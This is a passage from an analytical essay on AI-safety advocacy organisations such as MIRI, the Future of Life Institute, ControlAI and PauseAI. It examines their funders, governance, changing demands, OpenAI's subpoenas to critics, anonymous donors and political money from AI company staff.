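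Jaan Tallinn, a co-developer of Skype, connects several of these organisations. He has donated to the Future of Life Institute and is one of its five directors. He also funded the grants in the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025). In the S-Process, Tallinn and a group of recommenders each estimate in numbers how much good additional money would do at each applicant, and he makes the final grants. The same fund is the main named supporter of the AI Policy Institute (AIPI). AIPI told prospective donors in 2026 that the fund had given it about $2.3 million over twelve months, although the two grants it listed add up to $1.635 million. AIPI had spent $1.12 million in 2025 and budgeted $3.87 million for 2026.

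MIRI's donors had a say in its new strategy. At the end of 2024 MIRI had $16 million in reserve, mostly in stocks and bonds, but did not know how many of the donors who had funded its alignment research would also fund a public campaign. It asked them for money and for their opinions, and warned that a poor response would force it to change its plans drastically. Its fundraiser a year later fell far short of its target. MIRI had good reason to consult the donors it depended on, but it never asked the public it meant to address what they thought of the strategy.

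ControlAI publishes less about its funding. It describes itself as a company limited by guarantee in Britain and a 501(c)(4) in the United States, and it lists its staff but no funders or directors. German law requires more disclosure, and the lobby register of the German Bundestag (2026) shows that ControlAI's American arm received between €110,001 and €120,000 in donations from February to December 2025. One donor, Secure Future Research, gave an amount in the same range, with no conditions on its use. The entry does not identify who is behind Secure Future Research, and it does not cover the British company, whose staff briefed Parliament. ControlAI has estimated that a budget of $50 million a year would significantly improve the chances of an international ban on superintelligence, according to Pulse Augur's *ControlAI seeks $50M yearly budget to ban superintelligent AI development*.

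PauseAI Global, the international body behind the protest groups, appealed for money in June 2026. It had spent less than $600,000 since 2023 and expected to run out of money that October. The Future of Life Institute spent more than 75 times that amount in 2025 alone.

The table compares six organisations. A dash means that the organisation's own statements about its finances and structure, as covered in this section, don't give an answer. It doesn't mean that the organisation refuses to give one.

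| Organisation | Main funders | Who is in charge | Do members vote? | Early demand | Demand in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI | Past donors, names — | Chief executive | — | Before 2023: technical research on alignment | International halt on the way to superintelligence |
| Future of Life Institute | Buterin; earlier Musk, Tallinn and Open Philanthropy | Board of five | — | 2015: research on beneficial AI, a ban on autonomous weapons | Ban on superintelligence; protection for children, families and workers |
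| AI Policy Institute | Survival and Flourishing Fund; individuals | Founder, as executive director | — | 2023: slow AI down to avoid catastrophe | Government action on AGI and loss of control |
| ControlAI | US arm: Secure Future Research; UK company: — | Founder, as chief executive | — | Late 2024: binding rules for the most powerful AI | Ban on superintelligence |
| PauseAI Global | Donations, grants and merchandise, names — | Paid executives under a board of three | No | 2023: pause | Pause until binding international safety rules exist |
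| PauseAI UK | Individuals, some of them anonymous | Director and a board of four that includes him | — | Pause | Pause by international agreement |

None of the six organisations explains in these accounts who appoints its directors. The clearest evidence on voting is PauseAI Global's legal form. Its *Legal Information* identifies it as a *stichting*, a Dutch foundation, which under Dutch law, unlike an association, cannot have members, so there are no members to vote. The board consists of the founder, Joep Meindertsma, and two others, all unpaid.

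PauseAI's volunteers had more say in its early years, when about twenty people shared the leadership and different ones attended each meeting. Since December 2025 a small paid team has run the organisation, and senior volunteers and chapter leaders give their views through an advisory council. PauseAI Global's *PauseAI Organization* calls the executive team "the decision-making body", while the board approves strategy and the annual budget. On Arnstein's ladder the advisory council ranks as consultation or placation. The change probably made PauseAI better at running campaigns, since it is hard for twenty people to decide anything quickly when attendance keeps changing.

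PauseAI's national groups are separate bodies, and the French one has more than a hundred paying members. But the international body sets the message. The charter of PauseAI Global (2026) requires new local groups to get approval before using PauseAI's resources, and chapters must keep to a common mission. The leaders can withdraw a chapter's right to use the name.

### Old demands in new words

If these organisations have only taken their old priorities to new audiences, their messages should change while their demands stay the same. If the audiences have gained influence, the demands should change on issues such as jobs, where the public's concerns differ from the organisations'.

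An organisation's demand may stay the same because the public agrees with it, or change for reasons unrelated to the public. MIRI's demand changed more than almost anyone's, from research to a worldwide halt, but this was because MIRI had lost faith in its research. ControlAI has also moved to a stricter demand, and there is no sign that voters asked it to. The best evidence of public influence would be an organisation making a demand it had no reason of its own to make, or giving up something it wanted.

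The jobs campaign that PauseAI's chapters ran in 2026, "AI is not just coming for your job", fits the first reading well. In France it produced a public survey that Le Monde shared with its readers, demonstrations in three cities, more than seventy testimonies and an estimated 1,000 emails to decision-makers. PauseAI's leaders describe worries about employment as an accessible way into a deeper conversation about extinction. That conversation leads to the same demand PauseAI has made since 2023.

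A pause would also delay job losses, so PauseAI is not misleading workers who are worried about their jobs. But it does not campaign for retraining, shorter hours or a share of the profits, which some workers may prefer. PauseAI's leaders list "drift" among the ways their movement could fail, and they rely partly on the licence for the name to prevent it. PauseAI UK has argued that having the demand in the name protects against "harmful distortions of our goals", though members of the public might see some of those distortions as their own influence on the campaign.

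PauseAI can answer that people agree with it once they have thought about the matter. After the London march of February 2026, its leaders reported that marchers who had come because of AI's present harms had settled on a pause "of their own accord" in the closing discussion. That would explain why PauseAI's demand has not changed, without any fault on its part. However, PauseAI was reporting on its own event, and people who had just marched with it are not a fair sample of those who care about present harms.

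The AI Policy Institute (AIPI) is the other clear case of continuity. In its first poll, the most common worry was that someone would use AI to hack personal data. Three years later, AIPI told donors that it stood out because it focused on AGI and loss of control, "as opposed to issues such as 'current harms'". About a quarter of its budget pays for polling, research and events. It defines success as a large increase in awareness of AGI and superintelligence in Congress and among the public, a measure that gives the public no say in AIPI's priorities.

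AIPI has not hidden any of this, and a group is free to specialise. It claims substantial credit for getting more than 30 members of Congress to discuss these subjects publicly without dismissing them, so specialising may be effective.

### Demands that allies changed

The Future of Life Institute has gone further than the others in taking up concerns it did not start with. The Pro-Human AI Declaration includes protections for children, families and workers, which do little to prevent extinction and had no equivalent in the institute's 2015 open letters. The institute has also funded work on such concerns. Its *Multistakeholder Engagement for Safe and Prosperous AI* lists grants for mobilising trade unions in Germany and Greece and for work with labour unions through Talk to the City, a platform for gathering opinions. Another grant supports a project on parents' concerns about how children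 use AI. The institute's *2025 Grants* includes support for an initiative on the relationship between governments and the big technology companies, a subject the ethics researchers had wanted the field to take seriously in 2023.

An organisation that cared only about superintelligence might still have paid for all this to win allies. The full title of the union and parent programme refers to the "engagement and education" of these groups, which suggests that the institute expected to do much of the teaching. Partners who receive its grants also have a reason to agree with it. Above all, the institute added new demands without dropping any of its old ones.

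Safety groups turned down a trade in the dispute over the Great American AI Act, a draft of nearly 300 pages that Representatives Lori Trahan and Jay Obernolte presented in 2026. Leicht explained in *The Flood* that the draft would have turned the most ambitious state laws on advanced AI into a more enforceable federal law and strengthened the federal centre that tests AI models. In exchange, it would have overridden many state laws on AI development, a step lawyers call preemption, which the industry had long wanted.

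Prominent safety groups rejected the draft. Americans for Responsible Innovation, which has ties to the Public First network, ran advertisements against Trahan that linked preemption to murders and school shootings and did not discuss what the draft would do for safety. Leicht attributed this partly to an alliance that safety groups had joined in 2025 to stop Congress from suspending state AI laws. Their partners included child-safety groups, unions and populists from both parties, most of whom would never give up state laws in exchange for narrow rules on advanced AI.

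If Leicht is right, the safety groups refused something they wanted because their allies cared about other things. That would be better evidence of the allies' influence than added principles, because the groups gave something up. But Leicht also said the groups expected a better deal later, as voters paid more attention to AI, which would have been a reason to refuse even without allies. They also had their own state laws to protect. Leicht admitted that he liked the draft, so he may have thought the groups gave up more by refusing it than they themselves did.

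In both cases, the influence came from organised groups with something to offer in return. A union can withhold its endorsement, and a parents' group can leave an alliance. Survey respondents and individual volunteers have no comparable power, and there is less sign that they have changed what any of the six organisations ask for.

### The search for hidden backers

Opponents of these organisations often claim that someone else is behind them. OpenAI made the most aggressive attempt to prove it. In early August 2025 it served Nathan Calvin, the general counsel of Encode, with two subpoenas, which are legal orders to hand over documents or give evidence. One was addressed to Encode, which had co-sponsored California's bills on advanced AI, and the other to Calvin personally (Krietzberg, 2025, *OpenAI’s Legal Battlefield*). By 20 October at least seven non-profits had revealed that they had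 received subpoenas, including the Future of Life Institute, the campaign group Ekō and the San Francisco Foundation, according to *These nonprofits lobbied to regulate OpenAI*.

The subpoenas arose from Elon Musk's lawsuit to stop OpenAI from becoming a more conventional company. OpenAI suspected that Musk or other competitors were supporting its critics. Its strategy chief, Jason Kwon, said that Encode had sided with Musk early in the case and that serving papers through a sheriff was normal procedure (The Decoder's *OpenAI accused of pressuring AI regulation advocates with subpoenas*). Ann O'Leary, an OpenAI lawyer, said the aim was to expose conflicts of interest. Calvin replied that OpenAI seemed to struggle to believe that Encode's staff "actually care about this" (The Decoder's *OpenAI alleges advocacy groups may be funded by competitors worth billions*).

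OpenAI had some grounds for asking about Musk. He had funded the Future of Life Institute in its early days, and a company being sued may ask whether its opponent is paying for a campaign against it. But OpenAI's requests went well beyond Musk. Tyler Johnston, who founded the Midas Project, a small group that watches AI companies, said OpenAI had demanded all the group's communications with journalists and lawmakers. Johnston denied any ties to Musk and pointed out that his group had criticised Musk's own AI company more harshly than OpenAI. The San Francisco Foundation received its subpoena after leading a petition to California's attorney general.

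The requests also burdened the people who received them. Encode, which had three full-time employees, called the episode terrifying in an account that Zvi reproduced in *OpenAI #15*. Johnston said insurers had refused to cover the Midas Project because of news about the subpoena (*OpenAI thinks Elon Musk funded its biggest critics*). OpenAI may not have intended to silence anybody, but a small charity that saw what happened to Encode would have reason to hesitate before supporting the next bill.

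OpenAI's interest in disclosure looks selective, given how its own side is funded. Its president, Brockman, was helping to fund Leading the Future that same year, a network whose non-profit arm can keep its donors secret. That doesn't make OpenAI's questions illegitimate, but a rule requiring every group in the dispute to name its large donors would have been fairer than subpoenas to one side.

In October 2025, David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was then the White House's adviser on AI, accused Anthropic of stirring up fear to achieve regulatory capture, the use of regulation to protect a company from competition. *Silicon Valley scares AI security advocates* observed that a clever strategy of this kind probably would not involve antagonising the federal government. Sacks was attacking a company, but critics often extend the charge to the non-profits that want similar rules.

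The charge of industry capture fits some of these organisations much better than others. Licences or audits can favour rich companies because a start-up may be unable to afford the lawyers. MIRI's 2023 proposal to the Senate had that weakness. Public First Action has the further problem that its largest known donor, Anthropic, would have to obey the rules the group supports. But it would be strange for a captured group to want a ban on superintelligence, which would stop Anthropic and OpenAI from pursuing their most valuable project. The Future of Life Institute, which demands such a ban, also refuses their money.

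Other conflicts of interest are harder to judge. Horizon, a non-profit that places technology fellows in Congress, began with Open Philanthropy's money. When reporters asked about a conflict of interest there, its director said that Horizon did not pursue particular policies, choose applicants for their beliefs about AI risk or send fellows to particular offices. His answer about choosing applicants would have been more convincing if he had also said what share of Horizon's money still came from Open Philanthropy.

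Most of these groups probably don't exaggerate for profit, though accusations of fear-mongering often assume that campaigners do. Their staff gave one another much the same warnings for years before there was an audience, and MIRI gave up the research it was known for. But sincere people can exaggerate too, as in the YouTube title that described blackmail as murder, and their warnings still need evidence.

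### Anonymous donors

The protest groups have a harder time answering the charge of astroturfing, because some of them conceal who funds them. Pull the Plug's backer is an anonymous person in the AI industry, and PauseAI UK also takes money from donors it does not name. PauseAI UK's director, Joseph Miller, said a suspicious outsider might imagine that the donor is an investor who wants protests aimed at a rival company, an AI company hoping to shape regulation, or a foreign state that would like Britain to slow down. A trader who had bet against AI companies' shares might pay for protests to lower their price, while one who owned the shares might pay for them because warnings about dangerous abilities also advertise the product.

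Miller also gave innocent reasons for donors to stay anonymous. An employee of an AI company may fear retaliation at work. Someone who gives to political candidates may not want a super PAC to attack them, and someone who funds respectable think tanks may not want to embarrass them by being linked to street protests. PauseAI UK considered keeping donors' identities secret even from its own staff, so that nobody could influence it, but rejected the idea because outsiders could not check that it didn't know.

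PauseAI UK finds out who its donors are and leaves decisions to its board. Anyone who gives more than £1,000 must provide a name, email address and country. Donors who give more than £10,000 must also say where the money comes from, whether they are acting for anyone else and whether they have major financial interests in AI. PauseAI UK will return a gift if the donor tries to influence its strategy, and it applies similar checks to advisers who recommend gifts on behalf of wealthy people.

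The board is the weak point. Miller describes its members as representatives of the people PauseAI UK claims to speak for, but they are Miller, Meindertsma and two other long-standing members. They may well be honest and careful, but they also want PauseAI UK to survive, and "a large fraction" of the money it could get comes only on condition of anonymity. An outside auditor could do the same checks with less temptation to approve donations. PauseAI UK could also publish each large donor's industry and share of its income without naming them, so that supporters would at least know whether AI company staff provided a tenth of the budget or most of it.

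Miller admitted that secrecy harms his own cause, because his group wants a pause to seem like common sense but has donors who will not defend it in public. He is willing to take money from AI company employees, partly because he thinks some of their jobs may help make AI safer. Refusing it would also punish the employees most willing to fund opposition to their own companies.

### Persuasion and consent

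All these organisations could argue more broadly that every advocacy group tries to persuade people. Campaigners against drunk driving did not ask drivers what to demand or hold a ballot before asking for stricter laws. A founder who believes something important may raise money, repeat the message in whatever words work best for each new audience, as any competent advocate would, and leave the public to agree or not.

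This is a good defence of the right to campaign. It also explains why PauseAI can complain in its charter about "a handful of developers behind closed doors" even though a few executives decide its own strategy. PauseAI cannot impose a pause itself. It has to convince a government that voters can replace, whereas a company can build a more powerful model without asking either.

But a group's right to persuade people does not give it the right to speak for them. The Future of Life Institute claims to have asked humanity about superintelligence, which promises more than ordinary lobbying does, and it is fair to ask what the institute would do if people gave an answer it opposed. Defending the right to persuade also does not address the small number of donors. If Tallinn and a few others decide which groups can afford staff, the debate may look open to the public, but a few people have already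 selected the arguments in it.

PauseAI US was involved in one plan that would have given voters a real chance to refuse. In *AMA PauseAI US needs money ask founder exec dir Holly Elmore*, Elmore described working with the legal scholar Gabriel Weil on a version of SB 1047 for a Californian ballot initiative. It would have made developers strictly liable, so they would pay for harm even if they had not been careless. Elmore and Weil were looking for funders to get it on the 2026 ballot. The sponsors of an initiative still write the question, but they cannot stop the result from taking effect if they lose.

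### Money from AI company staff

The number of donors may soon grow. Leicht warned in 2026 that safety-minded employees of AI companies were about to become very rich as their employers went public. He expected many of them to spend money on politics, and thought only a few groups, all with similar tactics, were ready to receive it. Anthropic's shares began trading in November 2026.

Leicht is concerned more with backlash than with corruption. He argues that putting more money through the same small, recognisable group of organisations would strengthen the opposition as well as the campaign, because opponents can attack the group, raise money against it and warn candidates to keep away. They do not need to match its spending, since publicising a scandal costs little. He thought that AI money had already begun to turn every race it entered into a fight about AI, giving cautious politicians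 a reason to avoid the subject.

Leicht wanted "an AI safety PAC in every backyard" instead. Conservative candidates would hear the case for safety from conservatives, and left-wing candidates would hear it from groups with no ties to the companies. He advised future donors to announce early which policies they would pay for, so that experienced political staff could start building organisations before the money arrived. He saw an advantage in these groups sometimes working against one another, because nobody yet knows which safety policy is best.

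Concentrating the money is defensible. A single network can choose the decisive races and keep to one message. Defenders of this approach also expect Democrats to lead on regulating technology, and Democrats cannot easily win without unions and child-safety groups. Leicht replied that money buys less and less once a candidate understands the issue and has a good way to talk about it. After that, the difficulty is winning the election, as Alex Bores's defeat in Manhattan suggested.

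Leicht anticipated the objection that this is "undemocratic, technocratic, elitist". He said he disliked how it looked too, but the money would come whether or not anyone approved. That may be true of the total, but donors and the groups they fund can still decide how much to disclose and who sets the agenda. Leicht proposed that Washington's organisations represent the beliefs of donors and experts "with far greater fidelity". Those donors disagree about a great deal, including whether to nationalise the laboratories and how much to worry about jobs, so his plan would produce a wider range of positions than exists now, but only among people who made their money at AI companies. People without that money, such as warehouse workers, would still have to find a candidate who happened to share their views on AI.
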